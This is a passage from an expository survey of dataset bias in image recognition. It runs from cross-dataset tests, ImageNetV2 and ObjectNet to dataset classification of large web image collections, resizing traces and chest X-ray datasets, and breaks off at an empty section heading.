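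They used twelve datasets whose categories Tommasi and Tuytelaars had matched in *A Testbed for Cross-Dataset Analysis*. In matching them, the pair found some clear cases of label bias. A "bat" was usually the animal, but in SUN it was sports equipment. A "saddle" was for a horse in Caltech-256 and for a bicycle in SUN, and two of SUN's "skateboards" were snowboards. Tommasi and Tuytelaars left such cases out, so these cases can't explain the results that follow.

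The neural features captured more about each image, including where it came from, so they made a classifier much better at naming the dataset. It improved even on four datasets with the same 40 categories in equal numbers, where it could not rely on one dataset having more cars or more animals. With the older features, it had mistaken some ImageNet pictures for Caltech-256 pictures, which tend to have white backgrounds and standard poses. The neural features corrected many of these mistakes.

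The object recognition results depended on the category. Two of the datasets were ETH80, which shows toys against a blue background, and MSRCORID, a set of photographs from Microsoft Research. With the old features, a classifier trained on ETH80's toy cars scored 25.2 on the photographs of real cars, and one trained on the real cars scored 9.7 on the toys. The neural features raised these scores to 90.9 and 93.8, but they hardly helped with cows. The classifier trained on toy cows scored 5.3 on the photographs, and the one trained on the photographs scored 10.4 on the toys, although both scored over 90 when tested on the dataset they were trained on.

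*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* offers two explanations. The first is that cows are flexible living things and vary more in shape than cars. The second is that the network had learnt its features by sorting images into 1,000 ImageNet categories, which included cars but not cows. This would be an example of ImageNet's bias affecting other tasks. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it compared only cows and cars in detail.

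The team then repeated the cow test, still taking the cows from a new dataset but taking the negatives, the images without cows, from the dataset the classifier had trained on. For the classifier trained on MSRCORID, the score on PASCAL cows rose from 14.1 to 69.4, and the average over the three other datasets from 21 to 57. So it could already recognise many of the unfamiliar cows, and much of its trouble had been with unfamiliar images that contained no cow. The classifier trained on toy cows stayed at about 10, so its problem was the cows themselves. Better network features do not remove negative set bias, because they can't make up for things missing from the classifier's negatives.

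A larger test used all 40 categories with 15 training images for each. These are the percentages of images that the classifier labelled correctly with neural features:

| Trained on | Caltech-256 | ImageNet | SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 73.2 | 56.1 | 20.2 |
| ImageNet | 64.1 | 64.9 | 22.7 |
| SUN | 21.4 | 23.2 | 30.1 |

The two object-centric datasets, Caltech-256 and ImageNet, were reasonably good substitutes for each other, but neither was a good substitute for SUN, nor was SUN for either of them. ImageNet's good results may be partly due to the features, which came from a network trained on ImageNet images.

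Whether the neural features had reduced the bias depends on how one measures it. With the old features, the Caltech-256 classifier went from 25.2% at home to an average of 12.2% elsewhere, a relative drop of about half. With the neural features it went from 73.2% to 38.1%, which is a slightly smaller relative drop but a gap of 35 points instead of 13. Tommasi and her colleagues argued that the percentage drop alone is misleading, since losing three quarters of a perfect score is not the same as losing three quarters of a poor one. They proposed a measure based on the gap in points:

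CD = 1 / (1 + exp(−(home − elsewhere)/100))

They described CD values close to 1 as a sign of strong bias, but the gap can't exceed 100 points, so CD can't exceed 0.73. CD ranks results in the same order as the gap, which is easier to read.

Some of the errors came from objects that appear together. ImageNet gives each image a single label, but people often appear in images labelled as something else. The longer version of *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* shows that a classifier trained on Caltech-256 often answered "people" for ImageNet pictures labelled "umbrella" or "laptop". That answer was reasonable if a person was holding the umbrella, but it counted as a mistake. With the old features, the same classifier did better outside Caltech-256 on a few categories, including windmills, lighthouses and skyscrapers. These objects fill most of the image in every dataset, so there is less room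 for anything else to differ.

Training on several datasets at once helped, but not enough. For PASCAL cows, the best classifier trained on four other datasets scored 34.3, against 53.7 for one trained on PASCAL. *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) presented a method that separates what datasets share from what is peculiar to each. This method usually beat simple pooling with the old features but usually did worse than pooling with the new ones. Continuing to train the network itself on the new task did not solve the problem either. After further training on Caltech-256, it labelled 86.4% of Caltech-256 images correctly but only 25.7% of SUN images.

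### How much of this was about scenes?

None of these experiments measured how often objects and scenes appear together. Torralba and Efros didn't count how many cars in each dataset were on roads, or check whether a classifier did worse on cars in unfamiliar places. The 48% drop they found in car classification could have come from classifiers that relied heavily on streets, or from classifiers that relied on the angle of the car.

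The cut-out cars are the best evidence that scenes were not the only difference between the datasets, because a classifier still named the right dataset three times as often as chance with most of the surroundings gone. Datasets can also differ in things that are neither objects nor scenes, such as the resolution traces that Saleknia and Sabokrou found. Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, looked for bias in small, seemingly blank areas of each image. If a classifier can do better than chance on such an area, it must be using something a person would not consider part of the picture's content.

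Torralba and Efros worried that a boat classifier might rely on the water around boats, so they wanted its negatives to include plenty of water without boats. But they had no way to test whether a set of negatives was large enough for this, because the test would require a huge number of labelled images, and they left the question for later work. Their test with swapped negatives doesn't answer it, because that test used detectors for cars and people.

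A cross-dataset test can't reveal a bias that the datasets share. In slides from their talk, reproduced in the University of Washington's *CSE 590V* (2011) course, Torralba and Efros note that some bias "is in the world", and boats on water are an example. A classifier that relies only on water could therefore do about as well on a new dataset as on the one it was trained on, unless the new one contained more water without boats.

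## Does a fall in accuracy on another dataset prove bias?

A fall in accuracy on another dataset is not enough to prove bias, because scores can fall for other reasons. Torralba and Efros took the drops in their cross-dataset tests as evidence of strong bias, reasoning that a classifier trained on one fair sample of the world should work on any other. On that view, a classifier trained on dataset A whose score falls on dataset B must have learnt something peculiar to A. But B's images may be harder for any classifier, or its labellers may have defined the category differently. The category may be rarer in B, which lowers AP by itself. Or the model may be so weak that it would fail on slightly unfamiliar images whatever it had learnt from.

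### Classifiers that did better away from home

The two person classifiers from 2011 that scored higher on other datasets than on their own seem to show the opposite of bias. Torralba and Efros found that the one trained on PASCAL did 31% better on the other five datasets, and the one trained on ImageNet 63% better. Here are the two classifiers' AP scores, with those of classifiers trained on each test set's own dataset:

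| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL | 11.9 | 11.1 | 20.7 | 13.6 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet | 8.9 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 20.7 | 76.7 | 61.0 |
| The test set's own dataset | 16.1 | 26.6 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 99.6 | 78.4 |

The whole effect comes from Caltech-101 and MSRC, the two easy test sets. On the other three, the PASCAL classifier averaged 12.2, a drop of 41%, and the ImageNet classifier averaged 10.6, a drop of 49%.

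As with the car scores, comparing classifiers on the same test set removes the effect of that set's difficulty. The ImageNet person classifier scored higher on MSRC (61.0) than on ImageNet (20.7), but its MSRC score was 17 points below that of the classifier trained on MSRC. On five of the six test sets, the person classifier trained on the same dataset scored highest. The exception was ImageNet, where the Caltech-101 classifier scored 22.5.

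When two classifiers are compared on the same test set, the one that scores lower may have had poor training images and would do badly on any test set. Testing both classifiers on both datasets can rule this out. The PASCAL and ImageNet classifiers averaged 20.7 on their own test sets and 12.7 on each other's. Each classifier and each test set counts once in each average, so one hard test set or one poor training set can't explain the eight-point difference.

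Class proportions can't explain the fall in accuracy either, because Torralba and Efros always tested on 50 images with the object and 1,000 without. Different proportions could have changed the precision a great deal. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the images with people and mistakes 5% of the others for people. On 50 images with people and 1,000 without, it makes 45 correct detections and 50 false ones, a precision of 47%. With 500 images of people and the same 1,000 others, it makes 450 correct detections and the same 50 false ones, a precision of 90%.

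That leaves different definitions of "person", a weak method, and a real difference between the images.

### Repeating ImageNet

One way to narrow down the cause of a fall in accuracy is to build the second dataset by the same procedure as the first. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Their main worry was that a decade of tuning models on the same test images had inflated the scores. They collected Flickr photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and paid crowd workers to pick out those that matched a given category from grids of 48, using instructions based on ImageNet's. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

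Every model did worse on the new ImageNet test set, typically by 11 to 14 points. The best fell from 83% to 72%, a loss that Recht and colleagues equated with about five years of progress. With 10,000 test images, chance could account for only about one point. An old method with hand-designed features fell from 35% to 24%, about as far as the best neural network, so the models' weakness wasn't the cause.

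Tuning to the old test images didn't seem to be the cause either. If it were, the later models should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had the most opportunity to tune them. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new test set.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. For each image they had recorded the selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as a correct example of its category. From the same pool of Flickr photographs they built three test sets, and removed wrong labels from all three by hand:

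| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| To match ImageNet's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| From those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The most frequently selected | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Someone who had built only the third would have reported that ImageNet models generalise without any loss.

The first was supposed to be the fair comparison, because ImageNet's own images averaged 0.71. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that it was not, because each selection frequency came from only about ten workers and was therefore noisy. They compare this to matching two piles of coins, one rigged to land heads every time and one fair. If you flip every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will land heads all ten times. These look identical to the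 rigged coins, but they will behave like fair coins on the next ten flips.

ImageNet's images had already been selected for clarity, whereas most of the Flickr candidates were less clear. A high selection frequency was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr candidate than for an ImageNet image. When Engstrom and colleagues showed the images to 40 new workers each, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. They estimated that if the two sets had truly matched in selection frequency, the models' accuracy would have differed by 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, instead of the original 11.7. Two simpler corrections left gaps of 5.7 and 4.6 points.

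So roughly 70% of the drop came from ImageNetV2 being harder, even though its builders had tried to make it equally hard. Some of the remainder may have a similar cause, because both the original workers and the later ones had approved ImageNet's images, while only the later ones had approved the new images. The correction also slightly weakens the case against overtuning, because an extra point of accuracy on ImageNet now corresponds to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on ImageNetV2.

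None of this work establishes why the harder images were harder. Recht and colleagues suggest object size, photographic filters or unusual poses as possible reasons. Unusual scenes could be another, but neither team measured them.

### Comparing models by effective robustness

The size of a drop also depends on how accurate the model was on the original test set. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on a new test set and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model loses 14 points rather than 5, but it is still more accurate on the new test set.

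Their solution is to compare each model with what its accuracy on the old test set predicts. They fitted a curve, β, through the results of 78 models trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance from that curve:

ρ(f) = accuracy of f on B − β(accuracy of f on A)

For ImageNetV2, the straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted is a good approximation to β. It predicts an accuracy of 1.11 times the ImageNet accuracy, minus 20.2 points. A model with 80% on ImageNet should score 68.6% on ImageNetV2, so one that scored 75% would have an effective robustness of 6.4 points. If the line holds as far as 90%, a model with 90% on ImageNet should score 79.7%, and one that scored 76% would have an effective robustness of −3.7 points.

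Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that most methods meant to improve robustness left a model close to the curve. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data. One trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories was 2.1 points above the curve, and some trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. But extra data didn't always help. One model trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the curve.

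Effective robustness is a way to compare models, and it says little about why the curve itself lies below equal accuracy. Recht and colleagues show that difficulty alone could produce the pattern. In their simple model, each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, s. The difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the classifier's accuracy is

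accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a number into the share of a standard bell curve that lies below it. A harder test set has a higher μ, which lowers every classifier's score and keeps the ranking the same. If one plots Φ⁻¹ of each accuracy, the scores on two such test sets lie on a straight line. Recht and colleagues offered this as an illustration and did not claim it was the true explanation.

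But bias could produce the same line, since all 78 standard models learnt from the same ImageNet images and probably picked up the same biases. If each model had a single level of skill and each image a single level of difficulty, a model could leave the line only by chance. Some models trained on other data do leave it, which suggests that part of the drop depends on the training images. Their gains are small compared with the gap, however, and Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The new images may be harder for crowd workers at a glance but still recognisable to a careful person.

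### ObjectNet

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to avoid the usual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints of objects in ImageNet. They paid crowd workers to photograph objects in their own homes, following random instructions from a phone app. The app gave the name of an object, without a picture, and a room to take it to (a kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom). It then showed a box in one of 50 rotations, and the worker turned the object to match the box and photographed it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. This produced 50,000 usable images of 313 kinds of household object.

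The app chose the room at random, so a kettle was about as likely to be in a bedroom as in a kitchen. Barbu and colleagues kept the photographs easy in other ways, with objects near the centre and rarely hidden.

ObjectNet and ImageNet share 113 categories. On these, six models from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. One of them, ResNet-152, got 29% of the ObjectNet photographs right. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects in the ObjectNet photographs correctly about 95% of the time.

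Barbu and colleagues attributed much of the drop to the random rooms, rotations and viewpoints. For ResNet-152, they found a gap of 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. But they ranked the rooms separately for each category before averaging, so the "best room" was whichever happened to score highest in that category, which exaggerates the gap. Suppose a category has 40 photographs in each room, and the model has a 29% chance of getting each one right. By chance alone, the best of the four rooms would then score about 15 points above the worst, on average. The reported gap for rooms is therefore weak evidence that the room mattered.

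Barbu and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet images, which they don't allow other users to do. With eight images per category, accuracy on the shared categories rose from 29% to 39%, and with 64 it reached 50%. In an earlier survey of eleven other datasets, eight images per category had raised accuracy by about 37 points. They concluded that ObjectNet was difficult because of its controls, not because of quirks that a model could quickly learn, but images that were hard for some other reason could have given the same result.

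### Cropping to the object

ObjectNet photographs often contain several objects, whereas most ImageNet photographs contain one, often in close-up. A model gets no credit for correctly naming an object other than the labelled one. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, therefore drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 ObjectNet photographs from the categories shared with ImageNet, and tested the models on only the contents of the boxes.

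Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole photographs. Borji's own code gave lower scores on whole photographs than theirs, possibly because they had processed the images differently. Compared with Borji's lower scores, the gain was 20 to 30 points. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Borji estimated that, even on generous assumptions, a gap of at least 15 points would remain between ImageNet and ObjectNet.

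The recovered points may not all be due to removing unfamiliar backgrounds, because cropping also removes competing objects and makes the right one larger. Another experiment by Borji, with ten categories from COCO, suggests how much this could matter. A network trained and tested on whole images got 66.9% right, one trained and tested on boxes got 78%, and one that saw only cut-out objects on a dark background got 80.3%. Cropping to the box added 11 points even though the training and test images came from the same dataset, so the scenes were no less familiar in the test than in training. The test had only 300 images, but it makes it likely that cropping would have helped on ObjectNet even if the objects had been in their usual rooms.

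Borji also found some wrong labels, and categories that are easy to confuse, such as bath towels, bed sheets and dishcloths. Some objects were very hard for people to recognise. The 95% that people scored doesn't rule this out, because they were naming the objects in a whole scene rather than identifying one isolated object. So ObjectNet is probably harder than ImageNet and less consistently labelled, but Borji still considered it a good test of recognition in realistic conditions.

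### Scores from models trained on the web

Researchers still use both test sets. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) uses ObjectNet to test a method for predicting a classifier's mistakes, and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses ImageNetV2 to test ways of adjusting CLIP, a model that matches images with text. However, the drop of 40 to 45 points was measured on models from 2018 and earlier, so it doesn't show how current models perform.

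High scores from newer models would also need a different interpretation. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that these test sets were designed to differ from ImageNet, while newer models learn from huge collections of web images. The gap between such a model's scores on ImageNet and ObjectNet therefore no longer compares its accuracy on the dataset it was trained on with its accuracy on another. A small gap could mean that the model recognises a kettle in any room, or that its training images included many untidy snapshots of people's homes, or even the test photographs themselves. Barbu and colleagues foresaw that last problem and put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet image to make copies easier to trace.

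### Changing only the scene

To find out whether the scene causes errors, a test has to change the scene and keep everything else the same, at least on average. Researchers have built similar tests for rotation. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) compares upright and rotated views of the same 3D model with no background, so the surroundings can't help in either view. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) places rotated models on suitable backgrounds, such as a jeep on a road. The study first discarded objects that a standard network often got wrong when they were nearly upright. The network recognised the rest 93% of the time in that position, compared with 76% for ImageNet photographs, so errors on the rotated views can't be due to objects that were hard from the start.

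Background-swap tests do the equivalent for scenes by putting the same object on different backgrounds. None of the dataset comparisons described here does this. A well-designed comparison can rule out hard test images or unequal proportions as causes of a drop in accuracy, but any drop that remains may not come from the scene.

Researchers could use ObjectNet to test fairly how scenes affect accuracy by deciding in advance which room is usual for each object, such as the kitchen for a kettle, and comparing accuracy there with accuracy in the other rooms. The photographs would still differ in camera, rotation and the particular object, but those differences should largely average out because the app assigned the rooms at random. They don't average out in a comparison between ObjectNet and ImageNet, because the rooms, cameras, clutter and objects all change together.

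## Can today's large image collections still be told apart?

The datasets that Torralba and Efros compared in 2011 were small, and several served a narrow purpose. Models now learn from collections of millions or billions of web images, built to cover as much of the visual world as possible. If these collections had come close to that goal, it should be very hard to tell which one a single image belongs to.

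Liu and He found that a neural network can usually identify which collection an image comes from. They repeated the 2011 game, now called dataset classification, with three collections. YFCC has 100 million images from Flickr, CC has 12 million images with text from across the internet, and DataComp has a billion images with text from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk. They trained the network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It classified 84.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

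Older and smaller networks could also tell the collections apart. AlexNet, from 2012, got 77.8% right, and a network with 7,000 adjustable numbers, instead of the usual 27 million, got 72.4%. Twenty machine learning researchers did much worse, averaging 45.4%, even though they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. They mentioned clues such as white backgrounds for DataComp, and people and scenery for YFCC.

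A network can also learn labels by memorising individual images, so Liu and He tried the same task on three random samples of YFCC, which differ only by chance. With up to 10,000 images per sample, the network could memorise which sample each training image came from, but it classified only about 33% of new images correctly. The 84.7% accuracy therefore reflects real differences between the collections.

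They then added LAION, ImageNet and WIT, which comes from Wikipedia, making six collections. Accuracy was above 80% for sixteen of the twenty possible combinations of three. The other four combinations all included both DataComp and LAION, and their accuracy ranged from 63% to 72%. A classifier that always recognised the third collection but guessed between these two would score 67%. The builders of both DataComp and LAION took images from Common Crawl and kept those that CLIP rated as close to their captions. Collections made in similar ways are evidently harder to tell apart.

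Two datasets can be told apart even when one was built to match the other. Recht and colleagues followed ImageNet's procedure to build ImageNetV2, but a classifier trained on only 8,000 images from each could tell ImageNet's test images from ImageNetV2's 81.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

### Does it matter which collection a model learns from?

Unlike the datasets in the 2011 cross-dataset tests, the web collections have no common set of labels, so Liu and He used a training task that needs none. The network receives two altered copies of each image, for example with different crops and colours, and learns to match them among copies of other images. Its loss is a measure of how badly it does this, so lower is better. These are the losses on new images:

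| Trained on | YFCC | CC | DataComp | WIT | LAION | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 1.76 | 2.20 | 2.67 | 2.08 | 2.76 | 2.03 | 2.25 |
| CC | 1.97 | 1.76 | 1.89 | 2.01 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 1.91 |
| DataComp | 2.22 | 1.89 | 1.77 | 2.16 | 1.80 | 2.02 | 1.98 |
| WIT | 1.97 | 2.06 | 2.24 | 1.74 | 2.29 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| LAION | 2.33 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 1.78 | 2.10 | 2.02 |
| ImageNet | 1.94 | 2.08 | 2.04 | 2.16 | 2.23 | 1.74 | 2.03 |
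| Equal mixture | 1.94 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.85 | 1.86 | 1.87 |

In every column, the network trained on the same collection had the lowest loss. The mixture took a sixth of its images from each collection and was no larger than the single collections. It had the lowest average loss, although it was never the best on any one collection. DataComp and LAION were nearly interchangeable, as expected given how hard they are to tell apart, but YFCC was a poor substitute for either.

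The table shows that the differences between collections affect what a network learns. It doesn't show how much they would affect object recognition, because a loss of 2.76 instead of 1.78 can't be converted into a number of missed objects. The size of the gaps also depends on the task. When Liu and He had networks fill in hidden parts of images instead, the pattern was similar but the gaps were much smaller. On YFCC, for example, the losses ranged from 0.419 to 0.429.

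### What gives a collection away?

Boya Zeng, Yida Yin and Zhuang Liu took up this question in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*. They converted the images from YFCC, CC and DataComp into forms that keep some kinds of information and discard others, then trained a new classifier on each form. With shorter training than Liu and He had used, their classifier got 82.0% right on the original images. These are some of the other results:

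| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Outlines of objects, without their names | 73.2 |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1 |
| Segmentation map, which assigns each pixel to one of 150 categories | 69.8 |
| Long caption written by another model | 66.1 |
| Short caption written by another model | 63.8 |
| Boxes around objects, with their names | 61.9 |
| The image's pixels in random order | 52.2 |
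| List of the objects present | about 52 |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5 |

Even the average colour of an image helps to identify its collection, mainly because YFCC's images are darker than the others. Where things appear in the image seems to matter little. When Zeng, Yin and Liu cut the images into squares 16 pixels wide and shuffled the squares, accuracy stayed close to 82%, so small patches contain most of the information needed to tell the collections apart.

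Outlines and object names overlap, since the outline of a car already suggests that a car is present. These percentages therefore can't be added together as separate contributions. A classifier given both the outlines and the named boxes got 73.1% right, no more than with outlines alone.

Zeng, Yin and Liu concluded that the collections differ a good deal in content. The objects most predictive of YFCC included traffic lights, telephone poles and clock towers. The objects most predictive of CC and DataComp were more often household items and products, such as vases, rings and dolls. YFCC images contained the most kinds of object and DataComp images the fewest.

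Some of these differences are probably selection bias, meaning they come from the way the builders gathered images. Flickr users upload pictures of landscapes and social events, while shops and advertisers put product pictures on web pages. DataComp's builders also selected images that resembled ImageNet's, which mostly show one object.

The way images are selected can change their content even when the subject stays the same. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) searched LAION for images whose text closely matched the text that had accompanied ImageNet images. In almost 70% of the categories, the LAION images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's. ImageNet's builders must therefore have selected images by appearance as well as by text, although the researchers may not have had all the text that was available when ImageNet was made.

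### The case for image size

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) noticed that the original images differ in size across the collections, which the earlier studies had not controlled for. Most images in the three collections whose height and width average around 100 pixels come from DataComp, while CC images are the most common around 640 pixels.

Liu and He resized every image and then cut out a square 224 pixels wide, which they argued kept a classifier from directly using the original sizes. But resizing leaves traces that a network can learn, though a person may not notice them. Enlarging a 100-pixel image fills in pixels the camera never recorded, usually by blending neighbouring ones, which blurs the image slightly. Shrinking a 640-pixel image discards detail and leaves sharper edges.

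To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three classifiers on the three collections, then gave them 1,000 computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. The classifiers assigned 75 to 83% of the textures to DataComp when the images were 100 pixels wide before resizing, and 49 to 57% to CC when they were 640 pixels wide. Size alone was enough to shift the answers, though the large textures were split more evenly among the collections.

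In another test, they shrank every image to 112 pixels and enlarged it again to 224, so that all the images went through the same final enlargement. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. The drop is consistent with classifiers relying on resizing traces, but halving an image's width and height also discards three quarters of its pixels, and some of the lost detail may have been content.

Liu and He had run a harsher version of this test, reducing the images to 64 pixels, and their classifier still got 78.4% right. A 100-pixel original has enough detail to fill 64 pixels, so the reduction should have removed most of the blur from enlargement, although subtler traces might survive. But they trained on a hundred times as many images as Saleknia and Sabokrou, so the two accuracies are hard to compare.

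Saleknia and Sabokrou trained classifiers on what they call residual images. They made these by resizing each image to 224 pixels, resizing it back and subtracting the result from the original, which left only what the resizing had changed. The classifiers got 88 to 89% right, more than those trained on the images themselves, so the traces are enough to identify a collection. But, like the background-only experiment of 2006, this doesn't show how much a classifier uses them when it has the whole picture. Residuals also tend to be strongest along edges, so they can still show the outlines of objects.

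Similar confusions have misled researchers who build detectors for AI-generated images. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) describes detectors that were more likely to classify an image as natural after it was compressed, because the natural images in their training data were compressed and the generated ones were not. In one collection examined in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), the compression settings stored in the files are enough on their own to separate real from generated images perfectly.

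### How much is left for content?

Resizing traces can explain a classifier's success with images much more easily than its success with captions, because captions contain no pixels. The captioning model worked from the original images and might describe a small image in less detail, but this seems unlikely to account for most of the gap between 33% and 64 or 66%.

Zeng, Yin and Liu also gave the short captions to an image generator and trained a classifier on the new pictures. The classifier matched 58.1% of them to the right collection, although the same generator had made them all and any trace of the original files' sizes could have survived only through the captions' wording. The main weakness of these tests is that the captioning model has its own biases. Zeng, Yin and Liu acknowledge that the results could change if a model they used had learnt from data very similar to one of the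 collections.

The higher score on outlines is weaker evidence that the collections differ in content than it seems. Zeng, Yin and Liu drew the outlines before resizing the images. If the lines had a fixed width in pixels, they would end up thicker in images that started out small, so a classifier could infer an image's original size from line thickness. The same problem could affect the boxes and segmentation maps. It doesn't affect captions, so the caption results are the best evidence that the collections differ in content.

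Saleknia and Sabokrou tried to measure content without training a classifier on the collections' names. They used DINOv2, a network that had learnt from unlabelled images to give similar features to different crops and recolourings of the same picture. They grouped the images into three clusters by the similarity of their features, then matched clusters to collections to give the highest accuracy. Accuracy was 47%, or 40% without compressing the features before clustering. The same method recovered the ten categories of a standard object dataset with 82% accuracy. They concluded that the collections differ much less in content than dataset classification suggests.

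Two collections can differ in content and still give low clustering accuracy, because clustering separates images by their largest differences. Suppose two equal-sized collections are each half cats and half cars, but all the images in one are indoors and all those in the other are outdoors. If cats and cars differ more in their features than indoor and outdoor scenes do, the two clusters will be cats and cars. Half of each cluster will come from each collection, so accuracy will be 50%, the same as chance, even though the scene always identifies the collection.

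In that example, four clusters would reveal the difference. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried between two and ten clusters on the real collections, and the agreement between clusters and collections never rose above about 9 on a scale from 0 to 100. This rules out a few large groups of images peculiar to one collection. But ten clusters are very few for collections that cover thousands of kinds of object, so clustering could easily miss smaller differences within each kind.

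Clustering missed a difference in one of Saleknia and Sabokrou's own tests. They used another network to sharpen and enlarge DataComp images, then tried to tell the new versions from the originals. Clustering scored 50.0%, which is chance, while a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same fixed features, scored 76.6%. They count this in favour of clustering, since the two versions show the same things and a measure of content should ignore the change. That is reasonable, but the probe's score also means that the features contained a consistent difference that the clusters didn't reflect. Clustering could miss a consistent difference in content in the same way.

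The linear probe may instead overstate how much the collections differ in content. On YFCC, CC and DataComp it got 66.9% right, about 20 points more than clustering with the same features, but some of that accuracy may come from image size. DINOv2's training discourages it from recording how an image was processed. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 networks and found that self-supervised ones like DINOv2 generally retained the least information about compression, sharpening and resizing. They still retain some, as the sharpening test shows.

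So content alone probably identifies an image's collection more than 47% of the time but less than 85%. The caption results fall in between, at about 65%, which is probably an underestimate because a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. Saleknia and Sabokrou themselves found differences in content among the images that clustering had placed correctly. About 85% of those from each collection fitted a single theme: people and indoor scenes for CC, products and graphics for DataComp, and outdoor scenes for YFCC. They chose the themes by looking at correctly clustered images, so the percentages exaggerate how distinctive the collections are. Still, the themes largely agree with what Zeng, Yin and Liu found by other means.

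It may be impossible to separate exactly how much image content and technical traces each contribute to a classifier's success, because the two are correlated. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined about 40 million web images that came with camera data in *Invisible Shortcuts*, and found, for example, that photographers tended to use longer lenses for football than for plots of land. A collection with more football will therefore contain more traces of long lenses, and a classifier that detects those traces is indirectly detecting football.

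Stojnić and colleagues also showed that networks use such traces to recognise objects. They recompressed ImageNet's images so that each category tended to have its own compression setting. The stronger they made this link, the more the networks' predictions depended on compression. When the link was strong, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell. A technical difference between collections can therefore harm recognition even when nobody can see it.

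### A case with no scenes at all

Chest X-rays are a useful comparison because they all show the same part of the body from the same direction. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025), Dack and Dai took 100,000 frontal X-rays from each of four public datasets, three from the United States and one from Spain. They stored all the images at the same size and compression, and made sure no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. They also cropped the images to the lungs and covered the upper corners, where hospitals' markings often appear. A network still identified the right dataset about 99% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

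Most of the signal was in brightness and texture. The network scored 97.8 when Dack and Dai cut the X-rays into patches and shuffled them, which destroys the anatomy but keeps the texture. It scored 62.5 when they shuffled all the pixels, which leaves only the overall mix of brightness. They concluded that anatomical structure was "largely irrelevant".

That is too strong, because a network given only the outlines of organs still got 89% right. The lungs took up more of the picture in the Spanish dataset, PadChest, than in the others, which could reflect either the patients or the framing of the X-rays. Image size may also have contributed, because PadChest's images were smaller than the rest before Dack and Dai resized them. Saleknia and Sabokrou's objection could therefore apply here too.

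The X-ray results show that a classifier can identify an image's dataset almost perfectly without any difference in objects or scenes between the datasets. A high score on web images, such as the surprising 84.7%, likewise doesn't establish that the collections differ in what they depict.

### From collections to cows on grass

Even if content explained all of the accuracy, objects could still appear in the same scenes in every collection. Suppose one collection has 100 images of cows, another of the same size has 10, and nine in ten cows stand on grass in both. A classifier that assigns every cow image to the first collection will be right for 100 of the 110 images, or 91%, only because that collection has more cows.

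Most of the evidence on objects comes from counting them separately from scenes. Zeng, Yin and Liu calculated what share of each object's images came from each collection, and found that dataset classification was more accurate for objects that came mostly from one of them. They also found that YFCC has more outdoor scenes. These separate counts don't show whether a dog in YFCC is more likely to be outdoors than a dog in CC. Researchers could find out by comparing the scenes in each collection's images of dogs, preferably with labels from people, since a model that labels the scenes might be influenced by the dog.

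Dataset classification also does not show what a model learns when it is trained to recognise objects. A network trained to identify which collection an image came from is likely to learn that YFCC is full of streets and landscapes, because that helps it give the right answer. But if the task is to recognise dogs, the network will learn about streets only if they help it predict which images contain dogs.

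## Why does training tie an object to its usual scene?

A network learns to use the scene when it helps predict the label. If most of the cows in a training set stand on grass, for example, grass helps predict "cow". The tie between object and scene therefore comes partly from how often they appear together in the dataset. It also comes partly from the way networks learn, which can favour the scene even when the object alone would be enough to predict the label.

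### Adding up the evidence

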